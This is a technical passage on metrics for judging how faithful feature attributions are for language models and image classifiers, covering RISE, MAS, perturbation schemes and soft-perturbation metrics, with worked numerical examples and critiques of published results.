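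The horizontal axis can measure either the fraction of steps completed or the fraction of tokens removed. The formula above uses steps of equal width, which is natural for equal blocks but less so for sentences. Suppose A has 70 tokens and B, C and D have 10 each. If the axis measures tokens, the first step covers 70% of it, and the area for the A-first order doubles from 0.2625 to 0.525. Counting tokens stops an attribution from getting a steep fall merely by removing the longest sentence first, but it also penalises the attribution when that sentence does contain the evidence.

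### Only the order counts

RISE uses the attribution scores only for ranking, so adding a constant to all of them leaves the result unchanged. Scores of 100, 3, 2 and 1 for the four sentences also give the same result as 4, 3, 2 and 1, although the first set indicates that the response depends almost entirely on A.

Very small differences in attribution scores, however, can matter a lot if they change the order. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes one point on the curve, and that point may move a long way if the swap is near the top of the ranking. An attribution that spreads its scores evenly has many near-equal neighbours, so its ranking is easily changed. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* gives this as the reason its own method, Grad-ELLM, did poorly on insertion.

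The experiments only partly support that explanation. Grad-ELLM weights tokens by a flattened form of the model's attention, and the paper also reports results with the original, more concentrated attention. On Llama 3.1 8B, flattening worsened the deletion score by about 5% and the insertion score by about 10%. On Mistral 7B, neither score changed by much more than 1%.

### Ties and negative scores

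When units have equal scores, the sorting routine decides their order, often by position in the prompt. Ties are common because they arise whenever a sentence's score is copied to all its tokens or a method sets negative contributions to zero. For example, an attribution that gives A, B, C and D the same score could get 0.2625 if the routine puts A first and 0.725 if it puts D first.

Averaging over several random tie-breaks removes this accidental effect, but each extra order needs up to $N-1$ more model runs. Removing all tied units in one step takes fewer runs. With all four sentences tied, the curve drops straight from 1 to 0 and has an area of 0.5, a reasonable score for an attribution that ranks no sentence above another.

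A negative attribution score means that the unit made the response less probable. Suppose three sentences score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Ranking by signed score removes the third sentence last, while ranking by absolute size removes it second. Both *Tracing the Evidence* and Martino and Tschiatschek rank by absolute size. This conflicts with the logic of the deletion test, because removing a sentence with a correct negative score should make the response more probable. An accurate attribution therefore wastes an early step and may push the curve up. Taking the running minimum hides the rise, but the step is still wasted.

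Ranking by absolute size also means that adding a constant to every score can change the ranking. Adding 0.5 to the three scores gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, which moves the third sentence from second place to last. VTRACE discards negative contributions when it builds its scores, so ranking by absolute size instead of signed value cannot affect its ranking, but it can affect the rankings of competing methods that produce negative scores.

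### Duplicate evidence

Suppose a prompt consists of two sentences that state the same fact, and either one is enough for the response. Only the second deletion has any effect, so the curve is 1, 1, 0 whichever sentence is deleted first, and the area is 0.75. If only one sentence had contained the fact, a good ranking would have deleted it first, giving a curve of 1, 0, 0 and an area of 0.25. The score is higher here because the prompt repeats the fact, and no attribution could lower it.

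When two irrelevant sentences are added, the deletion score depends on where an attribution ranks the two copies of the fact. An attribution that ranks both copies above the irrelevant sentences gets the deletion curve 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an area of 0.375. One that gives all the credit to one copy and ranks the other last gets the curve 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, with an area of 0.875, close to the worst possible. Both attributions score 0.875 on insertion, because the first sentence restored is sufficient in both cases.

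The second attribution may not deserve such a bad deletion score. If the model used only the credited copy of the fact, the attribution was correct about the original run. But once that copy is deleted, the model can use the other one, and the deletion test measures the response after that switch. Insertion is more informative here because it at least shows that the credited copy was enough.

Removing text in blocks can hide the problem. If an attribution gives both copies high scores and they fall into the same 5% block, they are removed together and the curve drops immediately. The same attribution could look worse with smaller blocks, even though its ranking is the same.

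### Papers that reverse the direction

A lower deletion score is better if the curve tracks support for the response, but worse if it tracks damage to the response. The flip probabilities in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* track damage, so higher is better for deletion and lower is better for insertion. On Llama, a random ranking averaged 0.231 on deletion and 0.213 on insertion. Value Zeroing, a method that blanks out each token's internal representation and measures the effect, averaged 0.286 and 0.150. The random ranking did worse on both tests, as it should if the stated directions are correct.

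Subtracting a score based on label flips from 1 does not turn it into a RISE score. In a task with two labels, if the probability of the predicted label falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the label stays the same, so a curve based on flips may barely change, whereas RISE would count the fall as a substantial loss.

In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction for a different reason. They work with models that answer questions about images, and they plot the perplexity of the expected answer divided by its perplexity with the full image. Perplexity is the reciprocal of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so it rises as the answer becomes less probable. A larger area is therefore better when they remove the highest-ranked pixels first, and a smaller area is better when they remove the lowest-ranked pixels first.

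These areas are also on a different scale. The curve starts at 1 and has no upper limit, and Bousselham and colleagues measure it only from 0% to 90% of the pixels removed. If removal had no effect, the ratio would stay at 1 and the area would be 0.9. On ImageNet images, DEX-AR scored 18.10 with the BakLLaVA model when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. Some published results are hard to interpret. With the Florence-2 model on ImageNet, all eight attribution methods scored below 0.9, between 0.78 and 0.85, when the top-ranked pixels were removed first. By the paper's definition, removing the supposedly important pixels made the expected answer slightly easier to predict on average for every method.

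## Computing MAS: adding the size of the attributions to the test

An attribution can rank the sentences of a prompt correctly but badly misstate how much each one mattered. To catch this error, an evaluator computing MAS uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. After each perturbation step, they compare the remaining share of the response score with the remaining share of the attribution, and penalize the RISE curve by the gap. This takes no extra model runs.

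### The density curve and the alignment penalty

Let $R_k$ be the rescaled response score after step $k$, written $\bar f_k$ in the RISE formulas. Let $a_1\ge a_2\ge\dots\ge a_N\ge 0$ be the attributions in the order of removal or restoration. The density curve $D$ is the share of the total attribution present in the prompt:

$$D^{\text{del}}_k=1-\frac{\sum_{i\le k}a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i},\qquad D^{\text{ins}}_k=\frac{\sum_{i\le k}a_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i}.$$

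The alignment penalty is $|R_k-D_k|$. Walker and colleagues add it in the deletion test and subtract it in the insertion test:

$$M^{\text{del}}_k=R_k+|R_k-D_k|,\qquad M^{\text{ins}}_k=R_k-|R_k-D_k|.$$

The evaluator clips these values to between 0 and 1 and takes the area under the curve, as for RISE. The penalty can only worsen a score, so a ranking's best possible MAS is its RISE score. Doubling every attribution leaves the shares unchanged, so the scale of a method's attributions doesn't affect its MAS.

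Walker and colleagues also suggest reporting the insertion score minus the deletion score, and they take a small difference to mean that the two tests disagree. Two mediocre scores also give a small difference, so it is safer to report both scores.

### The four sentences again

In the earlier example, deleting sentences A, B, C and D in that order gave the curve 1, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0. The three attributions below all rank the sentences in that order, assuming that the tied sentences in the peaked one stay in the order B, C, D.

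| Attribution | A, B, C, D | Density curve, deletion | MAS deletion | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05 | 1, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 0.2625 | 0.7125 |
| Flat | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 1, 0.72, 0.46, 0.22, 0 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| Peaked | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | 0.385 | 0.590 |

RISE is 0.2625 for deletion and 0.725 for insertion in every row. The matching attribution has no deletion penalty because its values equal the drops in the response score. The flat attribution gives the sentences almost equal weight. After the evaluator deletes A, 72% of the attribution is left but only 40% of the response score, which gives a penalty of 0.32. The peaked attribution overstates A's importance by giving it nearly all the weight, and its penalty at the same step is 0.37. The flat attribution still scores worse overall because its penalties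 at the next two steps are 0.36 and 0.17, compared with 0.08 and 0.04 for the peaked attribution.

Even the matching attribution is penalized slightly on insertion, because A and B together make up 90% of its total but restore only 85% of the response score. No attribution can avoid the penalty in both tests on this prompt, because the score falls by 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 under deletion but rises by 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 under insertion.

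### Proportional sensitivity

The penalty is based on proportional sensitivity, the requirement that attributions be proportional to effects. Walker and colleagues proposed it to replace the vaguer requirement that important features have high attributions and unimportant ones low. In their view, a metric should check the ratio of two attributions. If feature A has an attribution of 0.6 and feature B has 0.3, A should have twice the effect of B. Multiplying both attributions by a constant preserves this ratio, but adding a constant changes it, so a good metric should react to an added constant.

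Adding a constant to every attribution changes the MAS score. The proof is that $R$ stays the same, as it does under RISE, but the shares change, which changes $D$ and therefore the score. For instance, adding 0.5 to each number in the matching attribution gives 1.10, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.55, and worsens its MAS deletion score from 0.2625 to about 0.421.

The last step of the proof has a gap, because two different density curves can produce the same score if one lies as far above $R$ as the other lies below it. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, with attributions of 0.65 and 0.35, and the response curve is 1, 0.40, 0. After the first deletion, 35% of the attribution is left, so the penalty is 0.05. If 1 is added to both attributions, 45% is left and the penalty is still 0.05, so MAS is 0.475 in both cases. Exact ties like this are probably rare on long prompts, and the theorem still usually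 holds.

Adding a constant to an attribution can also improve its MAS score. Adding 0.1 to every number in the peaked attribution, for example, lowers its MAS deletion score from 0.385 to 0.325, because it flattens an attribution that was too concentrated.

The attribution that MAS leaves unpenalized depends on how the response is scored. In the earlier example, each of four deletions makes the response ten times less probable. If the response score is the summed log-probability, an attribution of 0.25 per sentence has no penalty. If the score is the product of the token probabilities, the attributions with no penalty are roughly 0.90, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001, even though the model and the prompt are the same. MAS therefore favors methods whose attributions happen to be on the scale of the chosen response score.

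### When the response drops out of the score

The formulas become simpler once the absolute value is split into its two cases. This algebra is not from Walker and colleagues' paper, though it follows directly from their definitions. In the deletion test, if $D_k\ge R_k$, then $R_k+(D_k-R_k)=D_k$. If $D_k<R_k$, then $R_k+(R_k-D_k)=2R_k-D_k$. The same reasoning works for insertion, so before clipping,

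$$M^{\text{del}}_k=\max(D_k,\;2R_k-D_k),\qquad M^{\text{ins}}_k=\min(D_k,\;2R_k-D_k).$$

When $D_k$ is above $R_k$ on a deletion curve, the attribution is more spread out than the response, and the value at that step is $D_k$ alone. This holds at every step for the flat attribution, so its score of 0.475 is the area under its own density curve. If the model had depended much more heavily on A, so that the response curve was 1, 0.10, 0, 0, 0, RISE would improve from 0.2625 to 0.15, but MAS would still be 0.475. When the attribution is more concentrated than the response, the response counts double.

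The area under the density curve has a familiar meaning. For equal steps and the trapezoidal rule, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{D_0+D_N}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}D_k\right)=\frac{1-G}{2},$$

where $G$ is the Gini index, the measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is 0 when all the attributions are equal and approaches 1 when a single unit has everything. The flat attribution has a Gini index of 0.05, which gives 0.475. So if an attribution is more spread out than the response throughout the test, its MAS deletion score measures how unequal its numbers are and nothing else.

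This effect can be large in published results. Pan and colleagues tested FlashTrace on code that Qwen3-8B wrote for 133 Python exercises, and report a RISE deletion score of 0.013 and a MAS of 0.173. By the formula above, $M$ is never below $D$ and never exceeds it by more than $2R$. If both scores use the same response curves, the area under the density curve is therefore between 0.147 and 0.173, which is at least 85% of the MAS. Most of any improvement on this score would come from a change in how concentrated the attribution is.

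### Repeated evidence and joint evidence

For the penalty to be zero at every step, each unit's share of the attribution must equal the fall in the response score when the evaluator removes it:

$$\frac{a_k}{\sum_i a_i}=R_{k-1}-R_k .$$

The ranking puts the largest attributions first, so this is possible only if the falls never grow from one step to the next. Duplicate sentences violate that condition because only the second deletion has any effect. The falls are 0 and then 1, and no numbers in descending order can match them.

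The opposite case is a question that needs two facts together, such as who directed a film and where that director was born. Removing either fact makes the response improbable. The table shows the scores for both cases when the prompt also contains two irrelevant sentences. When an attribution credits only one of the two relevant sentences, the other ranks last.

| Relevant sentences | Credit | RISE deletion | MAS deletion | RISE insertion | MAS insertion |
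|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one fact | half each | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.750 |
| Two copies of one fact | all to one | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Two facts needed together | half each | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Two facts needed together | all to one | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

With duplicates, clipping removes the penalty on equal credit from the deletion score. After the first deletion the response score is still 1, and adding a penalty of 0.5 gives 1.5, which the evaluator clips to 1. The area is therefore 0.375 instead of 0.5. The penalty remains in the insertion score, and giving one copy all the credit scores better than sharing it.

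Equal credit for duplicates does not seem to be a fault in the attribution, since the two sentences are interchangeable. Reversing the order of deletion gives the other sentence the fall of 0. Averaging over both orders gives each copy half the credit, as does the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result.

*Tracing the Evidence* uses the Shapley value to set the balance between image and text in VTRACE's scores. If masking the image alone or the text alone changed nothing, but masking both lowered the response's log-probability by 4, each would receive 2. DeltaTrace also splits joint effects equally when two inputs to a multiplication inside the model change together. MAS, however, tests both methods using a single order of removal. This mismatch seems to be a fault in the test, except where separate evidence shows that the model read only one of the copies.

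The joint-evidence case is more worrying for language models. An attribution that omits one of the two necessary facts gets a better MAS deletion score (0.125) than one that weights both equally (0.250), while the two get the same RISE deletion score. The insertion test catches the omission, because restoring one fact alone does not bring back the response. But Pan and colleagues report only deletion, as do Liang and colleagues, and both test on HotpotQA, where the questions require combining facts. Real prompts are less clear-cut, since one fact usually partly supports the response without the other.

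### How implementations differ

Two MAS scores computed by different code may not be comparable, even for the same model and prompts.

| | Walker and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Martino and Tschiatschek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | images | text | images |
| Attribution sizes | absolute values | negatives set to zero | largest absolute value over the three color channels |
| Response curve | forced to be monotonic | forced to be monotonic | forced to be monotonic |
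| Penalised curve | clipped, then rescaled | clipped, then rescaled | clipped only |

How the evaluator treats negative attributions has the largest effect of these. The density curve needs non-negative shares, so the evaluator has to convert the negative attributions of tokens that made the response less probable. Suppose three sentences have attributions of 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, and the response score changes by exactly these amounts as the evaluator removes them, so the attribution is perfectly accurate. After clipping, the response curve is 1, 0.2, 0, 0, and the RISE score is 0.233. If the evaluator sets the negative attribution to zero, MAS is 0.278. If the evaluator uses absolute values, MAS is 0.357, because the density curve then counts the opposing sentence as support that has yet to be removed. In both cases the MAS score is worse than the RISE score, even though the signed attribution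 is accurate.

CAGE avoids the choice by discarding negative influences before tracing influence through the response. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* acknowledges that negative influences can carry real information about inhibition, but argues that tracing them through many steps would make the values switch sign repeatedly and cancel out. Including that information would not have improved the MAS score.

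Liang and colleagues rank DeltaTrace's tokens by signed score for RISE but by the positive part of that score for MAS. In the MAS ranking, all the opposing tokens tie at zero, so their order depends on the sorting routine. The two scores can therefore come from different deletion curves, in which case the gap between them includes more than the alignment penalty.

Walker and colleagues force the response curve to be monotonic so that a penalty of zero is achievable, because a density curve can never reverse direction. In the simplified formulas, with the attributions fixed, lowering $R_k$ never raises a deletion value, and raising $R_k$ never lowers an insertion value. The adjustment can therefore only improve an attribution's score or leave it unchanged, as under RISE.

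Martino and Tschiatschek leave out the final rescaling, which normally has no effect. In the deletion test, $R$ and $D$ both start at 1 and end at 0, so the penalised curve does too, and after clipping it already spans the range from 0 to 1. The same holds for insertion, where the curves start at 0 and end at 1. The rescaling could matter in degenerate cases, for example when every attribution is zero or negative and no positive share exists.

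Clipping matters, as the duplicate sentences showed, but published numbers do not always include it. Walker and colleagues' MAS scores for the two warplane maps are the RISE area minus the penalty area, with no clipping. The penalty area is 0.183 for the noisy map and 0.067 for the clean one. The RISE areas differ by less than 0.02, so the reversal comes almost entirely from the penalties.

### The evidence from image classifiers

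Walker and colleagues' 2024 paper also tested MAS on a larger scale, comparing it with RISE and with a related pair of insertion tests called PIC. All of its experiments used image classifiers. The models were the convolutional network ResNet-101 and the vision transformer ViT-Base 16, and the datasets were ImageNet and RESISC45, a set of aerial and satellite scenes.

For the sensitivity experiment, they computed three kinds of attribution (plain gradients, left integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) for 1,000 images from each dataset. They then added to the attributions either a constant of 5% to 50% of the largest value or random noise of up to 3% of that value. The result is the distance between the original and altered curves relative to the original area, apparently in percent.

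The consistency experiment used 5,000 images to test whether a metric ranks three attribution methods in the same order on every image. It scored this with Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement between raters that is 1 if the order is always the same and around 0 if it is no more stable than chance. The last experiment replaced the usual baseline, the blurred or black image that stands for missing information, with random pixels or the dataset's average. It then used Spearman's ρ to measure how well each metric's rankings agreed with its rankings under the usual baseline.

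| Experiment | RISE deletion | MAS deletion | RISE insertion | MAS insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change after adding a constant | 0 | 21.1 to 27.1 | 0 | 20.2 to 27.5 |
| Change after adding noise | 1.6 to 5.0 | 4.0 to 14.0 | 1.5 to 14.2 | 9.8 to 18.2 |
| Same order across images (α) | 0.12 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.02 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Same order across baselines (ρ) | 0.05 to 0.37 | 0.47 to 0.68 | 0.05 to 0.51 | 0.16 to 0.55 |

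Each range covers the combinations of network and dataset. Including the insertion-minus-deletion scores, MAS was more consistent than the older metrics in 11 of 12 comparisons and less affected by the baseline in all 24. The exception on consistency was MAS insertion for the transformer on RESISC45, which scored 0.26 while one of the PIC tests scored 0.38. The advantage on noise was sometimes tiny. On ImageNet, MAS insertion changed by 14.65 and RISE insertion by 14.17 for ResNet-101, while MAS deletion changed by 4.00 and RISE deletion by 3.88 for the transformer.

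The result for added constants gives almost no support for MAS as a measure of faithfulness. RISE has to score 0 on that experiment and MAS almost has to score above 0, for the reasons given in the two proofs, so the experiment only confirms that the code implements the formulas. Adding noise is a fairer test because it can change the ranking and so affect RISE too. But the score in these experiments counts any movement of the curve, and a metric that moves more isn't necessarily more accurate.

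The density curve also helps with consistency and baseline invariance, although these look more independent because nobody wrote them into the formula. The curve depends only on the attribution, so it is the same under every baseline. A metric consisting only of the area under this curve would do well on all three experiments, even though it would never run the classifier and would measure nothing about the model. It would react to added constants and noise, and its rankings under different baselines would agree perfectly. It would also order the methods consistently if one of them reliably produced sharper maps than another, which is likely here because Walker and colleagues chose the methods for their large visual differences.

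It is also unclear whether the consistent order is correct. On ImageNet with ResNet-101, MAS reliably ranked guided backpropagation first, and guided backpropagation also produced the clean warplane map. But Adebayo and colleagues had reported in 2018 that its maps barely change when the upper layers of a network are filled with random weights. A map that depends so little on what those layers have learned is unlikely to be the most faithful explanation. Walker and colleagues hoped that MAS would encourage "sharp, low noise attribution maps", and their results may partly reflect a preference for sharpness.

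Still, more concentrated attributions do not always get better MAS scores. Martino and Tschiatschek compared versions of FRInGe with and without terms that smooth the path over which it collects gradients. On ResNet-18, the unsmoothed version that kept the method's geometry gave more concentrated attributions (a Gini index of 0.785 against 0.706) but worse MAS scores (0.399 against 0.597 for insertion and 0.330 against 0.264 for deletion). This fits the simplified formulas. Once an attribution is more concentrated than the response, concentrating it further increases the penalty, and the response counts double.

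### Is there any validation on text?

There seems to be no equivalent of these experiments for language models. Pan and colleagues adopted MAS as an established metric, and *Tracing the Evidence* followed them. The closest outside check is how well a method recovers planted or annotated evidence, which some papers report alongside MAS. If MAS measures faithfulness, the method with the best MAS on a task should usually find the most evidence.

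In Pan and colleagues' comparison of six methods, this holds for MAS on 5 of the 11 tasks with known evidence and for RISE on 8, with a tie on a ninth. In Liang and colleagues' comparison, which adds DeltaTrace, it holds for MAS on 8 of the 11 and for RISE on 7. These counts are rough, and neither score is clearly better by them. Many of the winning margins are small, the two papers share prompts and several sets of results, and the competing methods in Pan and colleagues' test explained the answer while the test scored the whole response.

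More fundamentally, recovery depends on which tokens rank highest and, like RISE, ignores the sizes of the attributions, so it cannot confirm that MAS evaluates those sizes well. That would require prompts in which several facts have known, unequal effects on the response. A synthetic task could supply them, for example by training a small model to add up clues with fixed weights. An evaluator could then check whether MAS gives better scores to attributions in the correct proportions than to attributions that are merely more concentrated.

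## Choosing how to remove text, and how much the choice changes the score

The formulas for RISE and MAS don't specify what it means to remove a token. An evaluator can delete the token, replace it, or keep it but stop the model from using it. Each of these perturbation schemes gives the model a different input, so the same attribution on the same prompt can get different scores.

### One sentence, seven schemes

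Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "The trial did not meet its main goal", and the response says that the trial failed. Assume that each word is one token. An attribution ranks "not" first, so the evaluator removes it first.

| Scheme | What the model receives | Positions of later words | Trace of the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting | The trial did meet its main goal | shift by one | none |
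| End-of-sequence token | The trial did (end of sequence) meet its main goal | unchanged | a break between two texts |
| Padding token | The trial did (padding) meet its main goal | unchanged | a filler token |
| Mask token | The trial did (mask) meet its main goal | unchanged | an explicit blank |
| Whitespace | The trial did (extra space) meet its main goal | usually unchanged | an odd gap |
| Attention blocking | the full sentence, but no other token can read "not" | unchanged | a skipped position |
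| Weakened embedding | the full sentence, with the vector for "not" shrunk or partly erased | unchanged | an unusual vector |

Cutting "not" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. The response becomes improbable, which is fair to an attribution that ranked "not" first, but its probability falls because of the new contrary evidence as well as the missing evidence. Cutting also shortens the prompt and moves every later word. If the evaluator edits the text and tokenizes it again, the words around the cut may split into different tokens, which no longer line up with the attribution scores. Deleting entries from the list of tokens avoids this. Cutting works best when the units are whole sentences, because a prompt with one sentence fewer is usually still an ordinary prompt.

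Substituting another token preserves the prompt's length and the positions of its other tokens. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) say in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that many implementations prefer substitution for this reason, and they warn that deletion results are comparable only under identical perturbations. The drawback is that the prompt then contains a token its writer didn't put there.

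The end-of-sequence token is a convenient replacement because nearly every model that generates text has one. In training it usually separates unrelated documents, so a model may treat the words before it as part of another text. Replacing "not" with this token could then make the response less probable because the model gives less weight to "The trial did", and the attribution of "not" would get credit for that drop too.

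Padding fills out short inputs so that a computer can process several at once, and the software normally hides it from the model. A model may therefore never have learned what a visible padding token means. If the evaluator hides the padding as usual, replacing text with padding becomes attention blocking. Many models have no separate padding token, and evaluation code then often uses the end-of-sequence token instead. In a paper, "padding" could therefore mean visible padding tokens, hidden ones, or end-of-sequence tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* replaces question tokens with the padding token, but for image regions it alters the pixels and re-encodes the image.

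Models such as BERT are trained to fill in masked words, so they are familiar with a mask token as a marker for a missing word. Most models that generate text from left to right, including Llama, have no such token. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) uses masking to test explanations of a classifier that detects dementia. Its deletion test masks the tokens with high attributions and records the fall in the predicted probability. Its insertion test starts with the selected tokens masked and then restores them. If both tests select the same tokens, restoring them brings back the original text, so the two tests give the same number.

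Whitespace exists in every vocabulary and carries little meaning. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) overwrote the top-ranked tokens with whitespace in prompts to three fine-tuned classifiers. Accuracy fell by about 8% to 27% on product reviews and by 35% to 57% on hateful posts. They compared three attribution methods but did not test randomly selected tokens, so some of the fall could come from the gaps rather than from the loss of important tokens. Tokenizers also tend to merge neighboring spaces, so the prompt may still get shorter.

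Blocking attention leaves the text unchanged. Attention is the operation by which each position in the model gathers information from earlier positions, and the evaluator can block every position from attending to "not". Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, use this scheme on Llama 3.1 8B because cutting would shift positions and require new tokenization. The block has to cover the rest of the prompt as well as the response, because otherwise "meet" and "goal" can still gather information from "not" and pass it on. For single tokens, this seems the least intrusive of the simple schemes, although it requires access to the model's internals.

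The last scheme changes the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Llama and Mistral models rescale each vector to a standard size before the first attention layer, which largely cancels the effect of multiplying the whole list by 0.5 there. Setting the list to zero, or erasing some of its entries, does have an effect, and soft perturbation uses this.

Shilpika and colleagues' own attribution method averages the response's probability over every token that could fill the gap, weighted by how well each one fits, instead of choosing a single substitute. The full version needs a calculation for every token in the vocabulary, which would be very slow to repeat at each step of a deletion curve.

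### The scheme also sets the zero point

Rescaling uses the response score for the fully emptied prompt, which looks different under each scheme. Cutting leaves nothing between the chat markers, while padding may leave a thousand filler tokens. The choice of scheme can therefore change the final score even if it doesn't affect how the model responds to partly emptied prompts.

Suppose the response scores in the earlier four-sentence example came from cutting, and that padding gives the same scores except for the emptied prompt, where the score is 0.10 instead of 0.30.

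| | Cutting | Padding |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the emptied prompt | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Rescaled deletion curve | 1, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 1, 0.57, 0.36, 0.32, 0 |
| RISE deletion | 0.2625 | 0.4375 |
| MAS deletion, matching attribution | 0.2625 | 0.6125 |
| MAS deletion, flat attribution | 0.475 | 0.526 |

The new zero point makes RISE scores much worse, but it stretches the curve of every attribution on the prompt equally, so it cannot change which one has the lower area. The order can change under MAS, because the density curve does not stretch with the response curve. In the MAS example, the matching attribution scores better than the flat one under cutting and worse under padding, although only the score of the emptied prompt has changed.

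### Soft perturbation

All the schemes so far treat a token as either present or absent. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead erase part of each token's embedding, in proportion to its attribution. They hoped this would keep the altered input closer to the model's training data and make the test depend on the sizes of the attributions as well as their order.

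Suppose "not" has an attribution of 0.9 and "its" has 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. To test sufficiency, the evaluator keeps each number in the embedding of "not" with probability 0.9 and each number in that of "its" with probability 0.1, and sets the rest to zero. To test comprehensiveness, the evaluator uses the same probabilities to remove numbers instead of keeping them, so "not" loses about 90% of its numbers and "its" loses about 10%. Every token changes at once, and the evaluator doesn't need to rank tokens or choose a cut-off.

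Write $p(X)$ for the probability of the model's prediction on the full text and $p(0)$ for its probability when every embedding is zero. Let $X^{+}$ be the input that keeps numbers in proportion to attribution, and $X^{-}$ the input that removes them in proportion. Provided that $p(X)>p(0)$, Zhao and Aletras's definitions of soft normalized sufficiency and comprehensiveness simplify to

$$\text{Soft-NS}=1-\frac{\max(0,\;p(X)-p(X^{+}))}{p(X)-p(0)},\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\max(0,\;p(X)-p(X^{-}))}{p(X)-p(0)}.$$

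Higher is better for both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. If the prediction has a probability of 0.9 on the full text, 0.5 with everything erased, 0.8 on $X^{+}$ and 0.6 on $X^{-}$, both scores are 0.75. Both are divided by the gap between the probabilities on the full and empty input, which RISE also uses for rescaling. Soft-NS is therefore the height of one point on a rescaled curve, and Soft-NC is the distance of another point below the full-text value, but these points come from random, partial erasure instead of ranked deletion.

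Zhao and Aletras tried two other forms of soft perturbation, adding random noise to the embeddings and disturbing the attention scores. Both did worse in early experiments, perhaps because they need careful tuning.

The experiments compared the soft and hard metrics by *diagnosticity*, the share of cases in which a metric gives a better faithfulness score to a real attribution than to a random one for the same input. They covered four tasks and five attribution methods, using BERT-type classifiers. Results for the hard metrics were averaged over cut-offs at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens.

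| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better in 16 of 18 comparisons. But random guessing would score 0.5, so Soft-NC barely beats chance and Soft-NS scores below it. Ties may explain some of this, since the formulas set every rise in probability to zero and a tie does not count as a preference for the real attribution. Either way, the experiment shows an improvement over weak metrics and gives little reason to trust the soft ones on their own.

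### Larger scores keep more words

Soft perturbation has a flaw that ranked deletion does not. The attributions set the probability that each part of the input is kept, so an attribution with a higher average keeps more of the text under Soft-NS and may score better for that reason alone. Xin Huang and Antoni Chan measured this effect in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, using Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb movie reviews.

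| Attribution | Expected words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.005 |
| Input×Gradient | 19 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 | 0.006 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.013 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.005 |

Soft-NS rises almost in step with the number of words kept. Random scores beat six of the seven real methods, all but Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own. The evidence is weaker against Soft-NC, because Soft-NC's values are all tiny and random scores get an ordinary result despite involving the most words.

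Their version of the test differs from the original in two ways. As they write the formula, a single random draw keeps or erases a word's whole embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras draw separately for each number in it. They also use the Hellinger distance to measure how much the model's probabilities change across all possible next tokens, instead of measuring the fall in one probability.

To remove the bias, Huang and Chan choose a target $\pi$, the share of the text to keep on average, and raise every attribution score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$ that gives this average over the $m$ words:

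$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi .$$

A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, without changing their order. π-Soft-NS uses the transformed scores as keeping probabilities. π-Soft-NC uses them as removal probabilities, so $\pi$ is the expected share removed. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

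For example, one attribution might give four words scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and another might give them the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. The original metric would keep 1.8 words on average for the first and 1.16 for the second. With $\pi=0.45$, the first needs a power of 1 and the second a power of one half, which turns the second set of scores into the first. The two attributions now get identical results at every $\pi$, apart from random variation. This removes the unfair advantage but also discards real information about size. According to the second attribution, the first word matters about three times as much as the next, while according to the first it matters less than twice as much, and MAS would distinguish between the two.

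Scores of exactly zero also cause difficulty, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. An attribution that gives zero to half the words therefore cannot keep more than half the text at any setting.

Equalizing the number of words changes the IMDb results considerably. On π-Soft-NS, random scores drop from second place to last. Value Zeroing rises from last place to first on one of the two models tested (Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and to second on the other. Averaged over five datasets, random scores come last on both models.

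The π-Soft-NC averages are less reassuring. Grad-ELLM comes first on both models, with 0.919 and 0.520, but random scores get 0.779 and 0.499. Random scores beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent (a method that swaps in substitute words) on the first model, and Input×Gradient and Saliency on the second. Huang and Chan argue that their metrics do not merely favor *dense* attributions, which spread importance over many words, because random scores are the most evenly spread and still do poorly. That argument holds for π-Soft-NS but not for π-Soft-NC, where random scores rank in the middle.

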